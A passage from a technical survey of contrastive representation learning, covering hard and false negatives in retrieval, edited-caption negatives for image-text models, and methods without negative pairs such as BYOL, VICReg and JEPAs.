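| Negatives | Ranking score | Relevant passages found in first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in-batch | 0.261 | 94.9% |
| Hardest in the batch | 0.256 | 94.3% |
| BM25 | 0.299 | 92.8% |
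| BM25 and random | 0.311 | 95.2% |
| ANCE | 0.330 | 95.9% |

Choosing the hardest negatives in each batch didn't help, presumably because the batches contained no hard ones. As with DPR, training with BM25 negatives improved the top of the ranking but reduced the number of relevant passages found overall. ANCE improved both. It started from an encoder trained on BM25 negatives, but that doesn't explain its advantage, since continuing to train the same encoder with BM25 and random negatives gave only 0.306.

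Re-encoding the collection is the slowest step and took about 10 hours on one processor for a set of web documents. Moreira and colleagues report that most leading embedding models instead use negatives that an existing model retrieved once, before training.

### Filtering with a stronger model

The passages closest to a query include many that answer it. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, examined the top unlabelled results for 100 MS MARCO queries and judged about 70% of them relevant. For the kilohertz query, the second result explained that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz. Using this passage as a negative would train the encoder to reject a correct answer.

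Qu and colleagues filtered out false negatives with a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and passage together and can therefore compare individual words. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors, but far too slow for searching millions of passages, because the network has to process each query-passage pair separately. They therefore used it only to check the top results, and kept a passage as a negative only if its relevance score was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the kilohertz query, they kept a passage about processor speeds.

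Sharing random negatives across eight processors, which multiplied the number of negatives by eight, raised the ranking score on MS MARCO by only 0.009, to 0.333. Unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score from there to 0.260, while filtered ones raised it to 0.364.

ANCE used unfiltered negatives successfully, so it is surprising that they did so much harm here. This may be because ANCE picked a single negative from the first 200 results, where relevant passages are probably less common than at the very top. Qu and colleagues used four hard negatives per positive. The systems also started from different language models.

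*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) illustrates the benefit of handling false negatives with the 12% improvement from ANCE to RocketQA. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the experiment within RocketQA is better evidence of this benefit.

### A threshold relative to the positive

NV-Retriever uses a cheaper filter. An existing embedding model, called the teacher, scores the passages for each query. A passage can be a negative only if

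$$s^{-}<0.95\,s^{+}$$

where $s^{-}$ is its score and $s^{+}$ is the score of the labelled positive. From the passages that pass, the method takes the highest-scoring ones.

The made-up scores below show how this differs from two older rules, one that uses a fixed ceiling and one that skips a fixed number of top results.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the positive | 0.80 | 0.60 |
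| Scores of the other passages | 0.78, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.66, 0.55, 0.50 |
| Below 95% of the positive's score | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| Below a fixed ceiling of 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.55, 0.50 |
| After skipping the first two | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The relative limit is 0.76 for query A and 0.57 for query B. A fixed ceiling of 0.70 discards a potentially useful negative for query A but keeps a passage for query B that scores higher than the labelled answer. Skipping two results does not take the scores into account.

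The relative rule can still keep a false negative, such as the passage scoring 0.74 if it answers query A in unusual words. The right percentage also depends on the scale of the teacher's scores. Adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but lower query A's limit to the equivalent of 0.71 on the original scale, which would exclude that passage.

Moreira and colleagues found that 95% worked best in their tests. *NV-Embed* (2024) adopted the same rule with a teacher of about 7 billion parameters. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies it to page images, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher.

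### Relabelling with language models

A language model can judge directly whether a passage answers the query. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare each query's hard negatives with its labelled positives. The larger GPT-4o then checked the examples that GPT-4o mini flagged.

They found at least one false negative in 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO examples, or 67% (the paper's text gives 56%). The share was 33% for Natural Questions and under 3% for a set of scientific papers. They tried three ways of handling these false negatives. The table shows the average nDCG@10 for each on 16 search tests from the BEIR collection. nDCG@10 measures ranking quality and is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order.

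| Treatment of false negatives | E5-base | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Discard the whole training example | 0.506 | not tested |
| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Removing false negatives had little effect, so most of the gain from relabelling came from the extra positives. Huynh and colleagues also found on ImageNet that treating suspected false negatives as positives helped more than removing them. The gain from relabelling was larger on the seven tests whose subject areas were missing from the training data, where it raised E5-base's score from 0.425 to 0.445.

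False negatives were probably much rarer here than in RocketQA, which could explain why removing them had less effect. Of the examples with any false negatives, 58% had only one, and MS MARCO examples had 25 hard negatives on average. In RocketQA, most of the top unlabelled results were relevant.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use an open language model, Qwen3-32B, and treat partial answers separately. The model first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these extracts by how well they answer the query, and their positions determine the new labels:

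- A passage whose extract ranks above the labelled positive's becomes another positive.
- A passage whose extract ranks below it is removed.
- A passage without an extract remains a negative.

For example, the method removed two negatives for a query about normal eye pressure because they gave the range as 10 to 21, almost the same as the labelled positive's 12 to 21. Keeping them would have trained the encoder to separate passages with nearly identical answers.

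| Treatment | E5-base | Mistral-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.546 |
| 95% threshold | 0.511 | not tested |
| Relabelling by GPT-4o | 0.515 | not tested |
| ARHN, removal only | 0.510 | 0.547 |
| ARHN, relabelling only | 0.511 | 0.551 |
| ARHN, both | 0.521 | 0.554 |

The E5-base results need some caution. On all 16 tests, the scores for relabelling only are identical to those Thakur and colleagues reported for removing the negatives that GPT-4o mini had flagged, which looks like a copying error. The scores for no treatment and for GPT-4o also match the earlier paper throughout, so differences in training may account for part of ARHN's lead. The Mistral results don't have this problem, and they again show a larger gain from relabelling than from removal.

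A labelling model that is too weak can make retrieval worse. When the smaller Qwen3-8B did the labelling, E5-base scored 0.501, below its score with no treatment. Qwen3-8B relabelled or removed an average of 7.0 of the ten negatives per query, compared with 3.8 for Qwen3-32B, and agreed less with human judgments. Even the larger model's agreement with people was moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.373, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

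### What goes into a batch

Another way to get hard negatives is to put similar examples in the same batch. Moreira and colleagues describe NGAME, a method that groups queries and positives by their current representations and builds batches from these groups. The only extra work is the grouping. Suppose the 100 hardest negatives for a query all lie in a group of 10,000 passages. A random passage from that group has a 1% chance of being one of them, so 127 in-batch negatives would include more than one on average.

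Mixing datasets has the opposite effect, because each dataset has its own style. If a batch of 1,024 pairs is split equally among four datasets, such as scientific abstracts, product reviews, legal texts and code, an encoder can narrow the candidates to 256 just by recognising the dataset, which lowers the loss by log 4, or 1.39. Filling each batch from one dataset removes this shortcut, because all the candidates then share a style. Gemini Embedding 2 does something similar with single-task batches.

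With single-dataset batches, the encoder never compares passages from different datasets, which could be a drawback if the finished system searches those datasets together. In the maze experiments, taking every negative from the anchor's own trajectory hurt performance, possibly for a similar reason.

Grouping similar examples also brings more false negatives into the batch. A batch about units of measurement might contain two queries for the same conversion, so each one's positive also answers the other. Wischounig and colleagues note that a similarity threshold can filter in-batch negatives too. The training program multiplies each negative's term in the InfoNCE sum by a mask, which is 0 if the similarity is above the threshold and 1 otherwise. The exact-duplicate rule in Gemini Embedding 2 would miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

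### Harder negatives over time

*e5-omni* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines increasingly hard negatives with a correction for false ones. The model represents text, images, audio and video in one space. Batches that mix these media contain many negatives that soon become too easy, as do batches that mix datasets.

At the start of training, e5-omni ignores the easiest 10% of each query's negatives. This share begins to rise after 4,000 steps and reaches 50% by the end. The remaining negatives are more likely to be false, so the loss subtracts a tenth of the positive's exponential from the sum of the negatives' exponentials. This simplifies the correction by Chuang and colleagues, which subtracts such an amount once for every negative.

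As in the original correction, a floor applies when the amount subtracted exceeds the negatives' total. This happens here once the positive's share among the remaining candidates passes about 91%, and the query then has almost no influence on training. The correction therefore also shifts training towards queries where the positive's share is still below that level.

Chen and colleagues tested each part on AudioCaps, where the model must find the right recording for a written description. The full model ranked the right recording first for 37.7% of descriptions. Ignoring a fixed 30% of negatives lowered this to 36.7%, and removing the correction lowered it to 37.0%. AudioCaps has about 4,400 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Both drops are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence that either part helps.

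### Popular items in recommender systems

Recommender systems often use the same kind of training, with a user as the anchor and an item the user chose as the positive. A popular film is the positive for many users, so it is also an in-batch negative for many others. If $q(y)$ is the share of positives that are item $y$, the density-ratio formula gives a best score of

$$\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y)}+c(x)$$

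Suppose a user is equally likely to choose either of two films, one of which is 100 times as popular overall. The popular film's score is then lower by log 100, or about 4.6.

The usual correction subtracts $\log q(y)$ from the score of every candidate during training, including the positive. The best uncorrected score then becomes $\log p(y|x)+c(x)$, which ranks items by how likely the user is to choose them. After training, the system uses this score without subtracting anything. The correction isn't always desirable, because popular films score lower without it, and this may help a system meant to suggest less obvious ones.

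## Do edited captions used as negatives teach image-text models word order and attributes?

Image-text models need negative captions that name the right objects but describe the image wrongly, much as search models need negatives that match the query's topic but don't answer it. If an image in a CLIP training batch shows a horse eating grass, the other images' captions might describe a kitchen, a football match and a birthday cake. The model can reject all of them by checking which objects they name. It would have to use word order to reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", but such captions almost never turn up in a random batch.

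The same applies to attributes. A model has to connect colours with objects only if "a black jacket and a blue sky" competes with "a blue jacket and a black sky". Without such negatives, the words alone identify the caption, so learning how they fit together barely lowers the loss. This is a form of feature suppression. Negation poses a further problem because captions rarely contain it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that people seldom caption a photo "a dog not on the grass".

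### Swapped captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested whether finding the right caption for an image requires word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and had existing models match the captions with images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. A model can therefore do well at the task CLIP trains on while treating a caption as an unordered "bag of words".

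They then built a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases. In the relation and attribute tests, the model chooses between a correct caption and one with two parts swapped. For a photo of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption describes an open cat and a crouched door. In the order tests, the model chooses between a correct caption and four scrambled versions of it.

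Their remedy, NegCLIP, continues CLIP's training on COCO with harder batches:

1. For each caption, swap two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases to make a negative caption.
2. For each image, add one of its three nearest neighbours to the batch, along with that image's captions.
3. Have each image pick its caption from all the real and swapped captions. The swapped captions don't have to pick an image, because no image matches them.

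If a model ignores word order, a caption and its swapped version get the same similarity to the image. With the swapped version as a negative, the correct caption's softmax probability is at most one half, and the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. To reduce the loss further, the model has to use word order.

| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
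| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

### Rejecting captions without looking at the image

A swapped caption often sounds odd, and a model can learn to reject odd captions without learning what they mean. Swapped captions are never positives, so under the density-ratio formula the best score for a recognisably swapped caption is as low as possible, whatever the image shows. The extra negatives in the maze and molecule experiments had the same weakness.

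In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the tests had this flaw too. They used two text-only models to choose between captions, one by scoring how plausible each sentence was and the other by scoring its grammar. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing test tasks.

Hsieh and colleagues designed their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove these clues. It has 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people discarded any that fitted the image. Hsieh and colleagues then computed how much higher each text-only model scored the correct caption than the wrong one. They discarded examples until every combination of score differences was as common as the same combination with the signs reversed. Afterwards, the text-only models chose the correct caption about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

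They also retrained NegCLIP with one kind of edit at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests made with the older editing rules and on SugarCrepe. Replacing means changing one object, attribute or relation to another.

| Further training on COCO | Older test, swaps | Older test, negation | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
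| Ordinary captions | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| With swapped captions | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| With negated captions | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| (People) | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.5 |

The model trained with negated captions gives the clearest example of a shortcut. It was almost perfect on the older negation test, but it did no better than an ordinarily trained model on swaps or replacements. The wrong captions in the negation test contain "no" or "not", so the model could reject them by spotting those words. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason.

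Swapped captions were more useful negatives. Compared with further training on ordinary captions, training with them raised accuracy by 25.7 points on the older swap test and by 5.4 points on SugarCrepe's. SugarCrepe has 912 swap examples, so the 5.4-point gain is probably not due to chance. But the difference between the two gains suggests that much of the 25.7-point gain came from spotting unnatural text.

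### One false detail

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests what happens when a correct description gains a false detail. For a photo of elephants near a log, "elephants" is correct and "elephants away from the log" is a half-truth. A model passes if it scores the correct description as more similar to the image than the half-truth. People checked all 1,437 comparisons against the images.

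CLIP passed 34.0% of the main set of comparisons on COCO, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and NegCLIP passed 53.8%. CLIP did worst on false relations, at 27.8%. A model that treats captions as bags of words would likely do the same, because a false relation often names a second object that is in the image. If a caption wrongly places something "away from" a log in the image, the word "log" raises the similarity and "away from" does little to lower it.

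The CS-CLIP method splits each caption into phrases that name an object or a relation. A language model changes one thing in each phrase, for example turning "brown horse" into "white horse". Training adds a second contrastive loss, which rewards the model for scoring the image as more similar to the correct phrase than to its edited version or to phrases from other images.

The next table breaks down the results by part of the method. Every model except the first was trained further on COCO. Zero-shot accuracy measures how well a model classifies images by comparing them with class names, without training on labelled examples.

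| Training | False object or attribute | False relation | Average of 16 other tests | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 40.2% | 27.8% | 52.0% | 63.6% |
| Ordinary captions | 62.6% | 25.1% | 52.8% | 62.0% |
| Edited captions (NegCLIP) | 62.2% | 45.5% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Phrases without edits | 66.9% | 25.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% |
| Phrases and edited phrases | 74.8% | 77.6% | 54.8% | 60.7% |
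| Edited captions and phrases (CS-CLIP) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 57.8% | 59.9% |

Only edited text helped with relations, and it helped in full captions as well as in short phrases. Putting the same kinds of edits into full captions gave 82.7% accuracy on false relations, although accuracy on false objects and attributes fell to 66.5%. The content of the edits therefore explains most of the gain in relations.

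A model could also pass the half-truth test by always giving shorter descriptions a higher similarity. Kargi and colleagues checked for this by also adding correct details to the short descriptions. CS-CLIP ranked the correct longer description first, the short one second and the half-truth last in 58.2% of cases, compared with about 17% for a random order. So it responds to what the added words mean, but less reliably than one would infer from its 76.4% on the main test.

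Some of the gain may depend on the language model that wrote the edits. CS-CLIP was trained on edits by Qwen, and its accuracy on false relations fell from 79.2% to 63.4% when another model, Mistral, wrote the test edits. The Mistral test is probably harder, since the original CLIP's accuracy also fell, from 27.8% to 21.3%. But CS-CLIP lost more than twice as many points.

### Short phrases instead of edited captions

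Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that edited captions are unnecessary. A long caption names so many things that a bag of words is enough to find its image, but a short phrase like "a red couch" is harder to match. Other images in the batch may show a blue couch or a red car, and the model has to connect the colour with the object to rule them out. These hard negatives come from real data, so they contain no traces of an editing rule for the model to exploit.

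The C2LIP method starts from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. It extracts the noun phrases from each caption and treats all of them as positives for the image. A further loss uses each phrase to select the relevant parts of the image before they are merged into one vector. After training, the model runs exactly like SigLIP.

Pham and colleagues also tested earlier models on SugarCrepe++, a stricter benchmark with two differently worded correct captions per image. A model is right only if it scores both correct captions higher than the wrong one, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM are two other methods that train with edited captions.

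| Model | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe++, replacements | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 69.1 | 55.7 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP with further training | 85.6 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| C2LIP | 88.3 | 79.7 | 73.5 |

CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM beat CLIP on SugarCrepe but did much worse on SugarCrepe++. They may have learned to reject any unusually worded caption, which would help on SugarCrepe but hurt when one of the correct captions is worded in an unfamiliar way. Removing clues about grammar and plausibility from SugarCrepe therefore wasn't enough to prevent shortcuts.

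The table also shows how much these methods can reduce a model's general ability. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported no substantial loss on ordinary tasks, but in this comparison NegCLIP was 7.6 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. Kargi and colleagues' results suggest that the edited captions cause most of the loss. Further training on ordinary COCO captions lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 1.6 points, and adding edited captions lowered it by another 3.8.

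C2LIP lost some accuracy too, despite the claim in the paper's full title that it doesn't degrade zero-shot capabilities. The original SigLIP scored 76.1% on ImageNet and C2LIP scored 73.5%. Further training on the same data without the new losses gave 75.9%, so nearly all of the drop comes from those losses. Pham and colleagues explain that focusing on the most prominent object helps a model on ImageNet, while their training makes the model represent everything in the scene. C2LIP did improve at matching images with captions.

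The two 2026 papers have different results on whether phrases help without edits. Unedited phrases left the average of the 16 other tests almost unchanged in Kargi and colleagues' experiment, but the phrase loss alone raised average SugarCrepe accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3% in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

The number of phrases may explain some of this. Kargi and colleagues used batches of 128 images and compared each image with one phrase from each of the other 127. Pham and colleagues used batches of 768 images and all their phrases, about 2,300 in total. Suppose one phrase in 200 mentions a couch. A photo of a red couch would then be compared with an average of 0.6 phrases about other couches in the smaller batch and about 11 in the larger one. Without edited captions, the model has to use colour only when it must tell the red couch from these others. The papers also used different models,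 data and losses, so this explanation needs a direct test.

A short phrase such as "a red couch" fits many more images than a full caption does, so the other images in the batch are more likely to be false negatives.

### How many hard negatives, and when?

Training can also create hard negatives by altering the vectors of captions instead of their words. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from image-only methods. Its method, SNAP, averages pairs of caption vectors close to the image's vector or adds a little noise to one of them. SNAP makes artificial image vectors the same way.

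They found that mixing vectors to make negatives can go wrong in two ways. Image and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so some mixtures of the two land where no real caption would, and the model rejects them easily. Including the correct caption in the mixture makes a negative that is partly right. Even with both kinds of mixture excluded, accuracy depended heavily on the number of artificial negatives. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on about 1.7 million image-caption pairs. Half of the artificial negatives were captions and half were images.

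| Artificial negatives | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| 64 | 10.5% |
| 128 | 11.0% |
| 256 | 10.7% |
| 512 | 9.1% |
| 1,024 | 4.3% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the task becoming too difficult. False negatives may also contribute, since all the artificial captions come from the 256 captions closest to the image, which are the most likely to fit it.

The gain at 128 is small, and it required a fixed temperature because a learned one quickly dropped to its lower limit of 0.01 once the artificial negatives were added. With a smaller version of the image encoder, the average gain over three runs was only 0.2 points. These experiments show how sensitive training is to the number of hard negatives, but they measured classification and retrieval, so they don't show whether the negatives teach word order.

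*PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) trained image-text models from scratch on synthetic data. One language model wrote captions, another edited them, and image generators illustrated both versions. Each edited caption had a matching image and also served as a positive, so training did not reward the models for rejecting all edited text.

Early in training, however, a model can't yet distinguish horses from cows, let alone brown horses from white ones. PolyGen therefore starts without hard negatives and steadily raises their share of the batch to one half. Its loss also never uses the image generated from an edited caption as a negative for the original caption, because image generators often fail to draw small changes.

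| Use of edited captions | Change on general tasks | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, ordinary loss | +4.7% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Gradually, ordinary loss | +7.0% | 55.0% | 38.8% |
| From the start, new loss | +9.0% | 55.8% | 39.2% |
| Gradually, new loss | +12.5% | 56.4% | 40.5% |

The general tasks are classification and retrieval, and the changes are relative to a simpler model. A matching model trained without edited captions improved by 12.3%, so the schedule and the new loss together avoided the harm that edited captions otherwise did to general ability. There is much less evidence that they taught composition, because all the SugarCrepe scores are within seven points of guessing and the schedule without the new loss lowered them.

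Even a well-timed hard negative can have little influence in a large batch. In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) measured how the training push away from negatives was divided among them when each caption had one edited version. With a batch size of 1,024, the easy negatives together received at least 72% of this push. Smaller batches gave the edited version a larger share but produced worse models. Instead of shrinking the batch, the researchers add a margin to the edited version's score before the softmax. A margin of 2 makes the edited version count about 7.4 times as much.

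### Edits that leave the caption true

*FineGen* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog". The new caption may be just as true of the photo, in which case it is a false negative. It is especially harmful because its vector is almost the same as the correct caption's. If the model assigns almost no probability to the other captions in the batch, these two get about half each, and training pushes the image away from a true description with nearly half the maximum possible force.

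A language model given only the caption can't check whether the dog in the image is playful. FineGen therefore has one vision-language model propose an edit and another compare it with the image. The second model accepts the edit only if it is plausible in general but false of this image. Otherwise it describes the problem, and a third model rewrites the caption. The check and rewrite repeat until the caption passes.

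Kong and colleagues used this method to make over 147,000 negatives for ImageNet photos and reported that 96.7% of the attributes were valid. Training on them improved accuracy by 14.4% on the hard part of a benchmark for fine-grained attributes. That figure combines the effects of new descriptions, more negatives and the checking, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

Choosing a better word to edit also reduces the problem. Im and colleagues edit concrete words, which refer to things people can see or touch, such as "fire hydrant", and avoid abstract ones. They had an image generator illustrate the edited captions, then tested whether an existing model could match images with the right captions. It chose the right caption 92.3% of the time when the edits changed concrete words and 83.6% when they changed abstract ones. The concrete edits were therefore easier for the model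 to tell apart, but also more clearly wrong.

### What the edits teach

Edited captions have taught models to detect the kinds of change they were trained on, and part of that ability carries over to tests written in other ways. NegCLIP, which was trained on swaps, scored 53.4% on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, compared with 45.7% for CLIP. It did no better than CLIP on replacements, which it hadn't been trained on. None of these results shows a general grasp of grammar, and the best version of NegCLIP scored 23 points below people on SugarCrepe's swaps.

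Attributes and relations also seem to require different changes to the model. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces CLIP's failure to the comparison between image and text, not to either one alone. When Kargi and colleagues trained only the text encoder, accuracy on false objects and attributes reached 74.4%, as high as when they trained both encoders. On false relations, training either encoder alone gave about 50%, no better than guessing, while training both gave 79.2%. To use "near" or "away from", the model needs image and text vectors that encode position in the same way.

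## Do methods without negative pairs avoid these problems?

Some methods use only positive pairs. They train the encoder to give both members of a pair similar representations, and have other ways to stop it from giving every input the same output. These methods avoid false negatives because they have no negatives. But the encoder can still rely on anything that the members of a positive pair share.

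### Learning from a teacher

BYOL grew out of an odd result. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, took a network with random weights, whose representations gave a linear probe only 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They trained another network to predict its outputs, and that network's representations reached 18.8%. If predicting a poor network produces a better one, the better one can serve as the next target. BYOL does this continuously:

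1. Make two augmented versions of a photo. Give one to a student network and the other to a teacher network of the same design.
2. Pass the student's output through a small extra network, the predictor. Adjust the student and the predictor so that the result matches the teacher's output.
3. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's. Early in training, the teacher keeps 99.6% of its old weights at each step.

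With a ResNet-50 encoder, BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

A constant output would still give a perfect score, so it is surprising that BYOL doesn't end up there. Grill and colleagues offer a hypothesis. Let $z$ be the student's output before the predictor and $z'$ the teacher's output. If the predictor is as good as possible, the student's training lowers

$$E\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z'_i\mid z)\Big]$$

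This is the variation in the teacher's output that the student's output leaves unexplained. Discarding information from $z$ can never reduce it, so making the student's output constant doesn't lower the loss while the teacher's output still varies. A constant teacher would bring the loss to zero, but no gradient moves the teacher toward that solution, because the teacher is updated only by following the student.

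*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the slow teacher is optional. Its method, SimSiam, uses the same network for both versions of the photo. It treats one output as a fixed target and trains the network only through the other, a step called stop-gradient. With this step, a linear probe reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

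Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Each version takes a turn as the target, so without a predictor the gradients from the two halves of the loss add up to the ordinary gradient, and stop-gradient has no effect. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) suggests that the predictor and stop-gradient together counteract a drift of all representations towards a single vector.

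DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), removes such a common vector directly. Its student and teacher networks turn their outputs into probabilities over thousands of categories with no predefined meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher. Centering subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which prevents one category from dominating for every input. Sharpening divides them by a low temperature, which concentrates the teacher's probabilities on a few categories.

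DINO needs both centering and sharpening. Lepage and Dehak (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, switched each off in turn. Without centering, the teacher put nearly all the probability on one category, and without sharpening it spread the probability almost evenly across the categories.

### Penalties on the batch

Other methods prevent collapse through statistics of the whole batch. *Barlow Twins* (2021) computes the correlation, across the batch, between each number in one version's representation and each number in the other's. It pushes the correlation towards 1 for the same number and towards 0 for different ones. *VICReg* (2021) uses three separate terms:

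$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,s(Z,Z')+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ hold the representations of the two versions. The term $s$ is the average squared distance within positive pairs. The variance term $v$ penalises any number in the representation whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1, which rules out a constant output. The covariance term $c$ penalises squared covariances between different numbers, so they don't all carry the same information. The Greek letters are weights.

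### How close are these losses to contrastive ones?

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, showed that penalising covariances is closely related to pushing samples apart. Arrange a batch as a table with a column $k_i$ for each of $N$ samples and a row $r_a$ for each of the $M$ numbers in a representation. A contrastive penalty compares columns, and a covariance penalty compares rows:

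$$L_c=\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)^2,\qquad L_{nc}=\sum_{a\neq b}(r_a\cdot r_b)^2$$

For any table, they satisfy

$$L_{nc}+\sum_{a}\lVert r_a\rVert^4=L_c+\sum_{i}\lVert k_i\rVert^4$$

because the sum of all squared dot products, including those of a vector with itself, is the same for rows as for columns. If every column has length 1 and every row has length $\sqrt{N/M}$, the extra sums are constants. The two penalties then differ by a fixed amount, so lowering one lowers the other.

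A small example shows why the condition on lengths matters. Take three samples with two numbers each, placed on a circle of radius 1.

| Position of the three samples | $L_c$ | $L_{nc}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced around the circle | 1.5 | 0 |
| All at the point (1, 0) | 6 | 0 |

The contrastive penalty is much higher when the samples coincide, but the covariance penalty is zero in both cases. When they coincide, the rows are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which violates the condition. Without its variance term, VICReg would not exclude such cases.

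Real methods meet the conditions only approximately. SimCLR fixes the lengths of the columns and doesn't square its similarities, while VICReg roughly fixes the lengths of the rows. Garrido and colleagues therefore also changed VICReg into a contrastive method step by step, training each version for 100 passes through ImageNet. VICReg scored 68.13%. Replacing the squares with exponentials like those in InfoNCE gave 68.00%, and then comparing samples instead of dimensions gave 67.92%.

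SimCLR scored 66.33% with its original settings, and tuning and a larger output network raised this to 68.6%. Part of the improvement came from correcting an error in popular SimCLR code that made the gradients too small. Some of the reported advantage of methods without negatives may therefore come from better engineering. The theorem doesn't cover BYOL, SimSiam or DINO, which Garrido and colleagues connect to it only informally.

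### Are false negatives still a problem?

VICReg never uses a particular photo as a negative for the anchor. But when the conditions on lengths hold, its covariance penalty is equivalent to penalising the squared similarity of every pair of samples in the batch, including two photos of dogs. It therefore still pushes members of the same class apart.

The push is much less concentrated, though, because the gradient of a squared similarity is proportional to the similarity. In the earlier dog example, the second dog would get eight times the push of the bicycle, compared with about 1,100 times under InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. The push also stops once the similarity reaches zero.

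How much false negatives matter depends on the data. Lepage and Dehak trained models to recognise speakers from about 1.1 million recordings of 5,994 people. MoCo's queue held 32,768 negatives, of which about five, or 0.017%, came from the same speaker as the anchor. Using labels to remove these false negatives lowered the equal error rate only from 8.49% to 7.92%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. With so many speakers, avoiding false negatives is a weak reason to give up negatives.

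### A background that stays still

Dropping negative pairs does not address shortcuts in the positive pairs. The clearest evidence comes from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes these models as predicting the representation of a missing part of the data from the representation of the visible part. In video, the missing part can be the next frame.

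Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on a million short videos of a dot moving around a square. The model received the first frame and a list of the dot's movements, and predicted the representations of the next 16 frames. The researchers then used a linear probe to try to recover the dot's position. One version of the model prevented collapse with VICReg's penalties, and another used InfoNCE with negatives from other videos.

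Both versions worked when a distracting background changed in every frame but failed when the background stayed the same throughout each video, even though Sobal and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each type and strength of background. A model trained to reconstruct the frames still found the dot unless the background was very bright.

They also showed that ignoring the dot can give a perfect VICReg score. Suppose the background is random noise that stays fixed within each video, and the encoder copies some background pixels into the representation. The predictor can then repeat its input and make no errors. The copied pixels vary enough between videos to satisfy the variance term, and they are independent, so their covariances are zero. InfoNCE has the same weakness, since this encoder aligns positives perfectly and can spread different videos evenly.

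Another test used three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to the listed movements, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. The table gives the typical error in locating each dot in a square of side length 1.

| Training | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
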